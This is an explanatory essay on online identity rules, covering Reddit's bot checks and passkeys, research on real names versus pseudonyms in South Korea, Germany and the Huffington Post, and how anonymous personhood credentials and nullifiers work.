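Accounts that look automated but carry no label may have to pass a humanness check. Reddit considers signals such as how quickly an account posts, and Huffman mentioned web agents in his announcement. He described the checks as rare and ruled out verifying everyone. Accounts that cannot pass may face restrictions. People may still post text that AI wrote for them, unless a community prohibits it.

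Reddit also promised to make reporting easier and to count informal signals, such as a comment accusing another user of being a bot. Users worried that opponents of an unpopular view could accuse its holder of being a bot until Reddit demanded proof of humanness, and Huffman's post described no specific safeguard against this. One user said she lost an Instagram account to a false flag and couldn't get it back even after sending videos of herself. Someone who had hidden her profile for safety would have more reason to worry, since accusers could point to the empty page.

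### What a passkey proves

Reddit's preferred check for suspicious accounts is a passkey. When a user sets one up, their phone or computer creates a pair of cryptographic keys for Reddit alone, keeps the private key and sends Reddit the public one. To check the account, Reddit sends the device a random number. The user unlocks the device, which signs the number with the private key and returns the signature. Reddit then verifies the signature with the public key.

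A valid signature shows that whoever answered holds the private key, and normally that someone has just unlocked the device. It does not show that the person has only one account. One person can create and use passkeys for thirty accounts on the same phone, and Reddit cannot tell whether one person or thirty touched the sensor. Like any check at login, the signature also does not show who writes the posts afterwards.

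A passkey signature doesn't prove that someone touched a device. Password managers can hold passkeys, and a skilled operator could write one that signs Reddit's number without a touch. Reddit could reject that program's passkeys by requiring device attestation, but passkeys that synchronise between a person's devices usually don't provide it.

In a post quoted by Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*, Huffman called passkeys "a great starting point" but wrote that a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something". Like a CAPTCHA, a passkey check mainly slows down bulk abuse. If each check takes ten seconds of somebody's time, 100,000 accounts would take about 278 hours, while 30 accounts would take five minutes.

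He next listed biometric services run by other companies, such as World ID, which scans irises and can in principle verify that each user is a different person, as passkeys cannot. He wrote that the internet needs such services, in which account information, usage data and identity "never mix". He put government ID last, calling it "the least secure, least private, and least preferred" option, for use only where the law requires it, as in Britain and Australia. He promised that with every method, Reddit would not learn a user's real identity and the outside company would not learn the username.

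Huffman ranks the methods by privacy, which is nearly the reverse of ranking them by how much they can establish about a person. A passkey is enough for a forum worried only about unattended software. It would help little in a community that holds votes, because a patient person with a phone could still carry out a Sybil attack, using many accounts to pose as many people. At first, Reddit used only checks on the user's own device, such as passkeys and Face ID, and was still considering World ID, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*.

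### Results since March 2026

In June, Huffman reported that Reddit's systems blocked up to 23 million spam views and cancelled nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to PPC Land. In July, the company said language models were catching about 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day, according to Tech Brew's *The front page of the internet has an AI slop problem*. Reddit's models also screen accounts from registration, which could make hidden profiles matter less, since a bot removed on its first day has no posting history to hide.

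Reddit users' exposure to spam fell by 20 percent between January and March 2026 compared with the previous quarter, according to InternetUA's *Reddit почав воювати зі ШІ його ж зброєю* (2026). The March policy cannot be credited with this drop, because Huffman announced it with six days of the quarter left and the new labels arrived on the last day. The improvement more likely came from the language models Reddit had been using to find coordinated activity.

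These figures don't include how many accounts Reddit has asked to prove their humanness, how many passed, or how many of those that failed belonged to people. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether the checks catch bots or mainly inconvenience people who type quickly. The number of removals is also hard to interpret. Replacing all 100,000 accounts that Reddit removes in a day would cost about $9,300 at AccsMarket's price, so a high count may partly reflect operators who return with new accounts.

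The policy has an obvious gap in marketing, because a marketer with a phone can pass a passkey check as easily as a customer can. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes brands planting recommendations on Reddit in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. Novaknown, a small outlet plainly arguing against Reddit, found a seller offering upvotes at two cents each, comments from aged accounts at 20 cents, and posts from accounts with an established score at $15. It points out that Reddit never checks an account that raises no suspicion, and that the Zurich personas would have passed a check anyway because each had a researcher behind it. Both points follow from the policy as Huffman described it.

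An open posting history helps most when an account has been bought. Readers can see years of the previous owner's posts and may notice that an account that used to discuss football has suddenly started giving expert advice on mattresses. If the buyer hides the history, only Reddit and the moderators of communities where the account was recently active can make that comparison.

At the end of October 2026, Reddit announced that it plans to require people to log in before they can browse at all. Huffman said a key reason was to curb scraping and automated traffic, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). Reddit also has a commercial motive. Velasco (2026), in *Reddit Will Force Users To Log In As Google AI Cannibalizes Search*, connects the plan with falling traffic from Google, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit looks to move toward a logged-in experience*, reports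 that weekly users in the United States declined in the third quarter even as revenue rose 53 percent to $895 million.

A login requirement would make it slightly harder to read a stranger's history, but a harasser can get past it with a free account or one bought for nine cents. It would be a greater burden on readers. As heise online noted, many people in communities about illness or relationships read without posting. They have had no posting history to hide, but once they log in, Reddit can link what they read to an account.

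## Real names or pseudonyms: the two cases and the studies

Reddit's chief executive ranked government ID last among the ways to check a user. Others would start with it, because they believe people behave better when somebody knows their legal name. South Korea had a law based on that belief from 2007 to 2012, and researchers have studied its effects and those of naming rules on sites in Germany and the United States.

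"Real name" can mean several things. *Deliberation and Identity Rules* (Moore, Fredheim and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three properties of an online name. A name is traceable if someone, such as the platform or the police, can connect it to a person. It is durable if the user cannot easily replace it. It is connected if readers can link what the user writes in one place to the rest of the user's life. Platforms have combined these properties in different ways.

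| Naming rule | Can a user easily start again? | Do readers know who it is? | Who can find out? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposable pseudonym | Yes | No | Sometimes the platform or police, from an IP or email address | Huffington Post comments until December 2013 |
| Lasting pseudonym | No | Only if the user chooses | Facebook, which vouched for the account | Huffington Post, December 2013 to June 2014 |
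| Verified pseudonym | No | No | The site, and police who ask it | South Korea's larger sites, 2007 to 2012 |
| Displayed name | No | Yes | Anyone | Facebook; Huffington Post from June 2014 |

### The case for legal names

Supporters of legal names mostly argue that using them makes people more accountable. Randi Zuckerberg, then Facebook's marketing director, said in 2011 that people "behave a lot better when they have their real names down". The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whom Moore and colleagues quote, raised the related issue of fairness, observing that people who posted misogynistic abuse on an anonymous forum kept their real lives separate from it while the women they wrote about suffered in theirs.

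Supporters also expect identification to deter abuse and help its victims. South Korea's regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, defended the national rule on these grounds. The reasoning was that users who knew the police could find them would think before posting, and libel victims could find out whom to sue. The commission argued that people could still speak anonymously because sites did not have to show their names to other users.

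The state government of Victoria, Australia, proposed a narrower version in July 2026. A tribunal could order platforms to reveal who is behind an account in cases of vilification, which means stirring up hatred against a group (Stan, 2026, *Victoria proposes forcing social media platforms to unmask anonymous accounts*). The opposition doubted that the law would pass before the November election (The News International, 2026, *Victoria unveils new powers to unmask anonymous social media accounts*). Most users would keep their pseudonyms under such a law, but a platform can only reveal the information it holds. If it holds only a throwaway email address, the order achieves little unless platforms start collecting more information from everybody.

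A separate argument, about fake accounts, is that a platform can limit each person to one account if it keeps a record of the identities it has checked. *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (2025) extends the case to AI-written misinformation and proposes graded levels of anonymity instead of one rule for everybody.

### The case for pseudonyms

The Constitutional Court of Korea said anonymous speech should be protected because it lets people criticise the majority and the government despite pressure to keep quiet, and because it helps people without social or political power to influence policy. The court also thought that readers judge an anonymous argument with less regard to the writer's class, age or gender.

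Real names also reveal more online than in conversation. *Anonymity, Identity, and Lies*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight Institute, describes them as an index to permanent records that search engines and social media have gathered about each person. A landlord who searches an applicant's name might find what the applicant wrote in a bereavement group. If the applicant had used a pseudonym, the search would not find those posts unless someone had linked the pseudonym to the applicant.

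Abuse survivors are often in danger from someone who already knows their name. Many of the people interviewed for *Victim-Centred Abuse Investigations and Defenses for Social Media Platforms* (2025) had been abused by friends or colleagues. One, who had received serious threats on Facebook, advised against real names because they make people easier to identify. The Coral Project's *The Real Name Fallacy* cites a 2014 Pew Research Center survey in which roughly half of American adults who had been harassed online knew who had done it. These victims would learn nothing new from a real-name rule, and displaying their own names would help their attackers find them. The rule might help the other half, and the 2025 study calls anonymity a "double-edged sword" that also shields abusers.

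Some Reddit users make an account for a single question or confession, which they call a throwaway. Alex Leavitt's 2015 study of these "temporary technical identities" found that women were much more likely than men to use them. In a 2016 study of Reddit posts about sexual abuse, Andalibi, Haimson and colleagues found that people using throwaways were more likely to ask for support than people posting from their usual accounts. Researchers are still studying how moderators should handle throwaways, as in *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025).

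In *Online Masquerade*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz proposes pseudonyms as a compromise between anonymity, which protects abusers as well as dissenters, and identification, which makes speaking risky for both. She sees pseudonyms as a way to keep the risk low for desirable speech while imposing some consequences on wrongdoers.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea first required identity checks in a 2004 amendment to its election law, according to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*. In July 2007, it extended the rule to the largest general sites after a series of celebrity suicides that many people blamed on malicious comments (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*). The extended rule initially covered portals with at least 300,000 daily users and news sites with at least 200,000. In 2009, the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind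 of site, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153.

Before posting, a user typically entered a name and resident registration number, which identifies each South Korean citizen, and a credit-rating agency checked that they matched. The user could then post under a nickname. The site had to keep the identity record until six months after the post came down, so it kept the record indefinitely if nobody deleted the post. Online libel carried up to three years in prison.

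Cho, Kim and Acquisti (2012) measured the effect in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*. They collected 2,024,274 posts, written between 2005 and 2010, from the political forum of a leading portal where people used nicknames. They counted the posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before the law and the 60 days after it. They did the same for the summer of 2006, when there was no law, in case swearing usually changes at that time of year. They also compared the portal's forum with a newspaper's forum that had always displayed real names.

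| Share of posts with swear words | 60 days before | 60 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, 2007 (law took effect) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nickname forum, 2006 (no law) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 (law took effect) | 4.66% | 4.71% |

Swearing on the nickname forum fell by about 15 posts in every thousand. If it would otherwise have risen as it did in 2006, the law prevented swearing in about 22 posts in every thousand. Slanderous expressions also became less common, and swearing was still lower over the following six months. Little changed on the newspaper's forum, where readers could already see everyone's name. That forum ended up with more swearing than the one with verified nicknames, although the two had different readers.

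It is less clear how the law had this effect. Most large Korean sites already checked registration numbers at sign-up, so existing members did not have to do anything new, and the portal probably learned little new about them. But the law, and presumably the news about it, reminded users that the authorities could find them. Other countries might not get the same result from a check that users soon forget.

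Users who swore before the law were not clearly more likely to stop after it. Cho and colleagues identified 199 users who swore in the month before the law, and 31.65 percent of them swore again in the month after it. In 2006, the figure was 30.15 percent of 378 users. When the study divided these users by how often they posted, it found less swearing among the least active and more among the most active. The forum as a whole showed the opposite pattern, with the heaviest posters accounting for most of the improvement. Changes in who was posting, and how much, probably explain part of the fall in swearing. Average daily posts dropped from 462 to 388 in the three weeks after the law, although they had risen slightly in the same weeks of 2006. Participation recovered within six months.

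The regulator's own study found a smaller effect. The share of comments it classed as malicious fell from 13.9 percent in 2007 to 13.0 percent a year later, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012). The study may have measured abuse differently, since a comment can be cruel without containing any of the 34 swear words. Together, the two studies suggest that the rule reduced abuse a little.

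In July 2011, hackers attacked SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. Together the two sites had 35 million users, in a country of about 50 million people. The Korea Times reported that the stolen data included names, usernames, phone numbers and email addresses, as well as encoded registration numbers and passwords. Inside Privacy's *South Korea Plans to End Requirements for Internet Users* argues that the real-name law made the breach worse. That is partly right, but large sites were already collecting registration numbers before the law required it, so the law mainly prevented them from stopping.

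On 23 August 2012, the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule. The online newspaper Media Today had brought the case, along with three people who had tried to comment anonymously on YouTube and two news sites. The court accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim and that identity checks were a suitable means, but found that the state could achieve the same aim less intrusively. Police could trace an abuser through an IP address, and sites could remove or block a post when its victim complained. An abuser could also get past the check by entering somebody else's name and number.

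The court then weighed the benefits against the harm. It noted that the commission's own research showed no significant fall in abusive posts, and that users were moving to foreign sites and to social networks, which the rule did not cover. But everyone who wanted to comment on a major Korean site had to identify themselves, and many would probably stay silent for fear of punishment. The court objected that the rule treated all citizens as potential wrongdoers.

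### When readers can see the name

South Korea's rule let people keep using nicknames, so it could not show what happens when readers see a legal name. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016), in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement*, examined all 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions on the German site openPetition between 2010 and 2013. Signers gave the site their names and addresses but could hide their names from the public, as 29.2 percent of commenters did. The researchers searched the comments for 1,481 aggressive words and phrases, and about a fifth contained at least one.

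Commenters who showed their names were slightly more aggressive than those who hid them, even within the same petition and after allowing for comment length. The difference was about 2 percent on a logarithmic scale, or very roughly one more aggressive word per forty comments. It was larger on controversial petitions, on petitions connected with a scandal in the news, and among commenters who wrote about fairness.

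Rost and colleagues attribute this to the commenters' motives. Someone who calls a minister a liar on a petition page usually believes the minister deserves it, and so has no reason to hide. Signing the accusation also makes it more credible and wins more approval from people who agree. If that is right, real names deter only people who are ashamed of what they write.

However, commenters chose whether to show their names. Angrier people may have been more willing to sign, in which case forcing the others to sign would not have made them angrier. Rost and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish cause. Their "anonymous" commenters had also given the site their names, much like Koreans who posted under verified nicknames, so the study does not show how people behave when nobody knows who they are. It is still evidence against the idea that displaying names makes political argument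 polite.

Moore and colleagues studied the Huffington Post, which changed its commenting rules twice. Until December 2013, readers could comment under any name and open as many accounts as they liked, and trolls ran many at once. The site then made new users verify their accounts through Facebook but let them keep a pseudonym. In June 2014 it moved its comments to Facebook's own system, which displayed each commenter's Facebook name and could post the comment to that person's Facebook page. The researchers collected more than 45 million comments on over 50,000 articles from January 2013 to spring 2015.

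They measured "cognitive complexity", a rough indicator of how far a writer considers several sides of a question and gives reasons. A program counts certain kinds of words in each comment. Long words raise the score, as do words for cause ("because"), insight ("believe") and tentativeness ("perhaps"), among others. Negations and words of certainty ("absolutely") lower it. For each kind of word, the program measures how far the comment departs from the average, so that common words do not outweigh rare ones, and then adds or subtracts the results.

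Comments scored highest in the middle period, when people used lasting pseudonyms. The average score rose by 0.24 among the 47,657 users who commented both before and after the first change, so the improvement did not come only from trolls leaving. For comparison, an earlier study of debates in the Swiss parliament found a gap of 0.32 between speakers from government and opposition parties.

Scores fell when the site switched to Facebook names, and Moore and colleagues suspect the change in audience was the reason. Under a pseudonym, a commenter argued with strangers who read the same article, but on Facebook the comment might also reach colleagues and relatives. People may be less inclined to argue in front of their families, or may write mainly for friends who already agree.

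The evidence for this second change is weaker. The researchers had to recognise the same user in both systems, so they could follow only 8,805 people, all of whom had already chosen to appear with their Facebook profiles. Their names were largely visible before the rule changed, so the new rule can hardly have lowered their scores by revealing who they were. The wider audience and the different mix of commenters are more plausible causes. For people who had used pseudonyms, the study shows only the general decline.

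Both changes also affected everyone on the site at once, so something else, such as a change in moderation, might explain part of the result. Cognitive complexity doesn't measure politeness, since a calm, well-reasoned insult could score higher than a brief thank-you.

The neighbourhood network Nextdoor goes further than Facebook. Members join with a real name and home address and talk to people who live nearby. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two trials there, involving 200,000 users in all, of systems for hiding offensive content. Offensive posts can therefore be common enough to need a filter even on a site that has its members' addresses and shows their names to neighbours. The trials tested filters rather than names, so they do not show whether Nextdoor would be worse under pseudonyms.

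### Who loses under a name rule

Name rules cause the most trouble for people whose everyday names do not match their documents. In September 2014, Facebook suspended several hundred accounts, many belonging to drag performers who used their stage names. Chris Cox, then the company's chief product officer, apologised and explained that one person had reported them all as fake. Facebook had also locked out Native Americans whose surnames looked invented to its staff. In December 2015, it began asking people who reported a name to give more context, and let users explain special circumstances. In a 2016 article on the policy, Haimson and Hoffmann use the term "non-normative identities" for the people it affected most.

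The drag performers' case shows how people can use a name rule against others. The person who reported them needed to know only that their names looked unlikely. Reddit's plan to count accusations that someone is a bot carries a similar risk, though an accused user can pass a passkey check. A performer cannot pass a document check under her stage name if her passport shows another name.

Foreigners and Koreans living abroad often had no registration number, and Korea's Constitutional Court found that the real-name rule in effect denied them the right to post. People who stay silent are harder to count. Cho and colleagues found that posts fell in the first weeks, but they could not tell from their data whether the missing posts were insults or criticism of the government.

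### Identity schemes now

China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law required social media users to register personal information, though the amount varied by company, according to the China Media Project. A national scheme known as the Internet ID, which took effect on 15 July 2025, now checks identity separately from the sites people use. Nationality For All's *China* (2026) describes how people enrol by scanning an identity document with a phone, then submitting a face scan and a phone number. They receive a code and a digital certificate, which they can use to register on sites.

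The Chinese authorities say the Cyberspace ID scheme improves privacy because users give less personal information to each company. Biometric Update's *China approves Cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme* reports that more than six million people had activated an ID shortly before the scheme became law. China Daily says that joining is voluntary, and that platforms must offer the same service to people who verify themselves in other ways. The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 (2025) concluded from the draft that the scheme would violate international human rights standards.

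Both descriptions can be true, because they concern different recipients of the user's data. The hackers who breached a Korean portal in 2011 would have got less if it had held codes instead of registration numbers. But the Ministry of Public Security built the Chinese service and is well placed to know who holds each code, and perhaps which sites it is used on. Someone who fears their employer may be better off using the service than giving every site their identity card, but a dissident has more to fear from the ministry than from the sites.

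The best evidence in favour of identification also comes from China. *User Anonymity and Information Quality of Social Media* compares two popular investment forums that introduced real-name checks at different times under the 2017 law. Information quality improved on the forum that adopted them first, relative to the other. Li and Hui's *The Impact of Anonymity* looks at piracy in 1.9 million posts on three Chinese forums after the same law. Piracy fell briefly, then rose above its earlier level. Neither study measured abuse. Together, the two studies suggest that the effect of identification depends heavily on what people are doing, and that a temporary dip can look lasting in a short study.

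South Korea's real-name rule has partly returned. *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* (Choi) reports that in 2022 the court voted five to four to allow identity checks on public institutions' message boards. In February 2026, legislators introduced a bill that would make platforms verify users' nationality and block foreigners from commenting on political news during election periods. Open Net Korea's *Legislation Driven by Anti-Foreigner Sentiment in the Name of Elections* (2026) calls this a revival of the real-name system, because Koreans would have to prove their nationality too. It also argues that organised manipulation relies on automated accounts and money, and that its operators can easily get round a nationality check.

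Another bill, introduced three weeks later, deals with automation directly. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Amendment to Information and Communications Network Act to address overseas-based manipulation*, it would require large platforms to prevent bulk posting by automated programs and show which country each user is connecting from. Showing a user's country reveals much less than showing their name, but it would still matter to an exile or to anyone with few compatriots on a forum.

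### Why a lasting pseudonym may be enough

The Huffington Post results suggest that people write better when they have a name worth keeping, even if it isn't their legal name. Someone who has advised a home-repair forum on boilers for ten years would lose readers' trust if the moderators banned the username, and would have to earn it again under a new one. Regulars can also hold the adviser to past advice. Pseudonyms can have these effects without identity checks, but only if users keep the same name and can't easily get a new one.

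A legal name adds consequences outside the forum, such as a lawsuit or trouble with an employer. These consequences matter for threats and libel, but a real-name rule exposes everyone who posts to them, including a member who only wants to ask about a miscarriage. Identifying a poster only by court order in a particular case, as in the Victorian proposal, limits them to people accused of something.

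Durable pseudonyms also have a drawback. A throwaway account is useful because its owner can abandon it, and the Huffington Post's first reform deliberately made that difficult. A forum could allow each person a few names, as with personhood credentials, or let moderators approve throwaways in support groups. Both options let some abusers start again, though far fewer than open sign-up does.

The Huffington Post's pseudonyms also relied on identification. They lasted because new users needed a Facebook account, so Facebook could tell who was behind them even when readers could not. A site that wants lasting pseudonyms without this kind of identification needs another way to make new accounts hard to get.

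### What the studies leave open about bots

All the data on abuse and argument date from 2005 to 2015, when a convincing comment almost always had a person behind it. The studies examined how a naming rule changes people's behaviour, but a platform worried about AI agents also needs to know how many of their accounts the rule would keep out, which the studies did not measure. Rost and colleagues list bots and paid commenters among their limitations, but they thought bots were rare in their data because petition organisers had to hand over signers' names and addresses.

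The measures would also be misleading now. AI agents promoting a mattress have no reason to swear, so a forum full of them would score as very civil on a count of 34 swear words. Scores for cognitive complexity would be just as unreliable, since a language model can easily write long words, reasons and careful qualifications. Comments on Huffington Post articles could have scored higher than ever while people wrote fewer of them.

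Legal identification might work better against bots than it did against insults. An operator who needs a different person's identity for each account cannot easily open a thousand, whereas someone with one account can insult people under their own name. No study here tests this, and the number of commenters on the Huffington Post is weak evidence for it. That number fell steeply across the two changes, and Moore and colleagues take the fall partly as a sign that fake accounts had gone. But the fall must also include people who did not want to use Facebook, and the counts do not separate the two groups. Stolen identities would also weaken the check, as the Korean court recognized when it considered abusers who use someone else's number.

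Reputation may be a weaker safeguard against agents than it was against people. A person who spends ten minutes a day building up a pseudonym would lose about 61 hours of work if moderators banned the account after a year. If an agent posted one comment a day at a tenth of a cent each, its operator would lose about 37 cents.

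## The case for one anonymous credential per person

Banning an AI agent's account is a small setback for its operator, who can open another. A personhood credential is meant to make the next account hard to get, without asking for anyone's name.

Adler and colleagues published the proposal in August 2024 and revised it in January 2025. They leave open whether a government, a charity or a company should issue the credentials.

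The 32 authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and digital identity groups. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also co-founded the company behind the iris-scanning service World ID. Adler and colleagues disclose the connection and do not endorse any particular system.

### What an issuer has to guarantee

Under the proposal, an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential. It checks whether the person has enrolled before, and it either lets credentials expire or periodically checks that the original holder still has them. Adler and colleagues also require "unlinkable pseudonymity", meaning that the holder uses a separate pseudonym on each site and nobody can connect those pseudonyms with one another or with the enrolment, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

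Adler and colleagues propose limiting each person to one credential per issuer. A state could offer a credential to everyone with a tax number, for example, and a resident could get another from a different issuer. Because Adler and colleagues oppose having only one issuer, a limit of one credential per person in total is stricter than what they propose.

Proponents argue that an AI agent cannot get a credential by itself. Enrolment depends on an offline event, such as a visit to a passport office, and forging a credential would mean solving mathematical problems that had no known efficient solution when they wrote. An operator who wants a thousand verified accounts therefore has to persuade many people to sell or lend their credentials.

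This limit works regardless of what the accounts post. In 2017, bots sent nearly 18 million comments to an American regulator's consultation on net neutrality. A detector of AI-written text might catch some such comments, but it would miss a network of accounts that only reposts what real people have written. Credentials would restrict both kinds of activity. They could also help people whom a detector wrongly flags. Adler and colleagues imagine a man who can no longer speak fluently and makes phone calls using an AI-generated copy of his own voice. Companies' fraud filters mistake him for a scammer, and he has no good way to show that he isn't one.

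### Earlier versions of the idea

The cryptographer David Chaum worked out the main technique, the blind signature, in the early 1980s for digital cash. He wanted a bank to certify a coin without being able to recognise it later. The customer disguises the coin's number, the bank signs the disguised version, and the customer removes the disguise. This leaves a valid signature on a number the bank has never seen, much like signing the outside of an envelope lined with carbon paper. Anonymous credentials, which also date from the 1980s, use the same idea to certify facts about a person. Digital cash also needed a way to catch people spending a coin twice, and sites can catch a second sign-up in much the same way.

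The system must also prevent anyone from collecting several credentials. In 2002, John Douceur showed that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to vouch that participants are distinct, as Porcelli (2026) recounts in *Clear Human Web*. Blockchain developers later looked for "proof of personhood" so that they could give votes to people rather than to computing power or money. One suggestion was the pseudonym party, where everyone in an area gathers at the same time and each person leaves with one token. People can cover their faces because the organisers only have to count bodies, and nobody can attend two parties at once.

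*Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), by the computer scientist Bryan Ford, sets four goals for proof-of-personhood systems: inclusion, equality, security and privacy. Adler and colleagues chose the broader term "personhood credential" because proof-of-personhood projects often try to count everyone in the world once, and many hand out a cryptocurrency. A credential for the residents of one province would count as a personhood credential under Adler and colleagues' definition.

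Cryptographers have since tried to state exactly what such a system should guarantee. *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) defines ideal versions of Sybil resistance and unlinkability and constructs protocols that achieve them. It also adds credentials that people give one another to record reputation and real-world dealings. Proofs of this kind cover only the protocol, so they cannot show that a clerk in the issuing office properly checked a passport.

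### How a site recognises someone it cannot name

Most designs rely on a hash function, written H, which turns any input into a long number. The same input always gives the same number, a slightly different input gives an unrelated one, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the number to the input.

1. The holder's phone picks a random secret, s, that is far too long to guess. The secret stays on the phone.
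2. The phone computes H(s) and sends it to the issuer along with the holder's evidence, such as a passport. The issuer checks that nobody has enrolled with that passport before, notes that someone now has, and signs H(s). Anyone can check the signature, but only the issuer can make it.
3. When the holder joins a site, the phone computes n = H(s, site, period), where "site" is the site's name and "period" might be the current year. This number is the nullifier.
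4. The phone sends n to the site with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a secret s, that the issuer has signed H(s), and that n comes from the same s, this site's name and this year.
5. The site checks the proof and looks for n in its records. If n is new, the site opens an account and stores the number.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a woman has a red ball and a green one, otherwise identical, and her colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and she tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would be right only half the time, and the chance of her guessing correctly twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't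 know which one is red.

The phone does something comparable with numbers. If it showed the issuer's signature itself, sites could use the signature to track the holder, because it would be the same on every site. With the proof, a site sees neither the signature nor H(s). The holder also can't use a new secret for each account, because the issuer has signed only one. According to Porcelli, an existing scheme can prove possession of a signed identity document in under a second on a phone.

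Suppose Ana has a credential and wants to join a home-repair forum and a bereavement group, each of which allows one account per person.

| What Ana does | Number her phone sends | What the site does |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the home-repair forum in March | H(s, repair forum, 2026) = 7f3a… | Finds no match and opens an account |
| Joins the bereavement group in April | H(s, bereavement group, 2026) = c81e… | Finds no match and opens an account |
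| Tries the repair forum again in May, with a new email address and browser | H(s, repair forum, 2026) = 7f3a… | Finds the March entry and refuses |

If the two sites compare records, they find 7f3a… on one list and c81e… on the other, but can't tell that both belong to Ana. The issuer knows her passport number and may have kept H(s), but it can't help them because it would need s itself to compute either nullifier.

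The nullifier must be calculated from the site's name as well as the secret and the period. Porcelli points out that without the site's name, it would be the same on every site. Sites could then use it to track people, unless each person used it on only one site per period.

The forum could also allow three accounts per person. For example, Ana's phone could add a counter to the calculation, giving H(s, site, period, 1) for her first account and using 2 and 3 for the next two, and prove each time that the counter is no higher than three. The forum would see three numbers that look unrelated and couldn't tell that they came from one person, but it would refuse a fourth account.

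The mathematics protects only the credential. Adler and colleagues note that sites can still recognise people by their browsers, and Porcelli adds that two sites can match visitors by IP address unless the visitors use an anonymity network such as Tor. Timing can also reveal who someone is. In Porcelli's design, people collect a batch of anonymous tokens from the issuer and spend them later. If Ana collects hers at 9.02 and an unknown visitor spends one at 9.03, an issuer and a site that compare records can reasonably guess that the visitor is Ana. Her phone should therefore collect tokens well before she needs them.

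### How extra questions narrow the crowd

A user's anonymity set is the group of people from whom nobody can distinguish that user. If an issuer has 10 million holders, a site that accepts Ana's credential learns only that she is one of the 10 million. A proof that she is over 18 shrinks the set only slightly, to perhaps 8 million adults.

More specific questions reduce the number much faster. Suppose the site asks for her region, and there are 50 regions of equal size, which leaves 200,000 people. If it also asks for a ten-year age band that covers an eighth of them, 25,000 remain. If it then asks for her town, and the town has a hundredth of the region's people, 250 remain. If one in fifty of those uses a home-repair forum, Ana is one of about five people, although she has never given her name and has proved only her answers to three reasonable questions.

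A site that asks for her region when she signs up and her age band a year later can still store both answers under the same account. Her posts add more clues. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, notes that 33 bits of information are enough to single out one person in the world. One bit is a fact that halves the remaining group, and 33 halvings reduce eight billion people to about one.

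The issuer's name can also help identify the holder. Porcelli warns that where each country has its own issuer, the credential shows which country the holder comes from. That hardly matters to a German on a German forum, but it could matter a great deal to the only member from a small authoritarian state. Cryptographers are working on proofs that show the issuer is on an approved list without revealing which issuer it is. The European Commission's specification for zero-knowledge proofs in its planned identity wallets does not include this feature.

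### The loss of the second account

Buterin's essay makes the strongest objection to the scheme, and it applies even if the cryptography works perfectly. He wants zero-knowledge proofs to replace ordinary identity checks, because a site that only needs to know someone isn't a bot shouldn't receive their passport. But he thinks much of the remaining danger comes from the rule of one identity per person.

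Buterin argues that people who use pseudonyms generally need at least two accounts, one for their ordinary life and another for everything else. An average person can now get about five Google accounts without much trouble, but would have only one if sites switched to a credential and allowed one account per credential. Buterin expects sites to choose this stricter rule because it suits their business, regardless of what the cryptography would let them offer. He has no data on this, but the incentive is plausible, given what a single profile is worth to advertisers.

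Suppose a former partner finds Ana's account on the repair forum and starts threatening her. Today she can abandon the account and open another under a new name. Under a strict one-account rule, her phone would produce the same identifier, 7f3a…, and the forum would refuse her, so she would have to stay where he can find her or leave. Some Reddit users also use throwaway accounts to ask for help after sexual abuse, which they could not do on a site that had already counted their main account.

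Coercion is harder to deal with. Anyone who gets hold of s can compute Ana's nullifier for every site she might have used, and find her accounts wherever the sites publish or hand over their lists. Even without s, an official who knows that each person has only one account can demand to see it, and she has no second account to keep back. Buterin mentions the American government's demand that visa applicants make their social media accounts public, and he expects employers to make similar demands. As a partial defence, he suggests having the phone and the site compute the nullifier together, so that users cannot prove which account is theirs without the site's help. But a government that can pressure the user may also be able to pressure the site.

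Adler and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They note that a site could allow three accounts that nobody can link, and ask whether people should have a legal right to several verified pseudonyms in some settings. But their proposal still lets the site set the number. If a site allows only one account, a person with one credential is in the position Buterin describes, and the credential's designers can't do much about it.

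### Three replies and their price

Each reply gives people a way to have or get another account, which also helps anyone running a Sybil attack. A forum might have 990 ordinary members with one account each, and ten people whom a mattress company pays to praise its products.

| Rule | Accounts the ten can hold | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|
| One account per person | 10 | 1.0% |
| One account per credential, three issuers | 30 | 2.9% |
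| Five accounts per person | 50 | 4.8% |
| A new account each month, after a year | 120 | 10.8% |
| Five accounts per credential, three issuers | 150 | 13.2% |
| No limit, if they open 1,000 | 1,000 | 50.3% |

Allowing each person five unlinked accounts would solve Ana's problem with her former partner. He couldn't make her reveal the others, and the forum wouldn't know which they were. The company's ten employees would have 4.8 percent of the accounts instead of 1 percent, which is enough to fill a thread about mattresses but far from enough to take over the forum.

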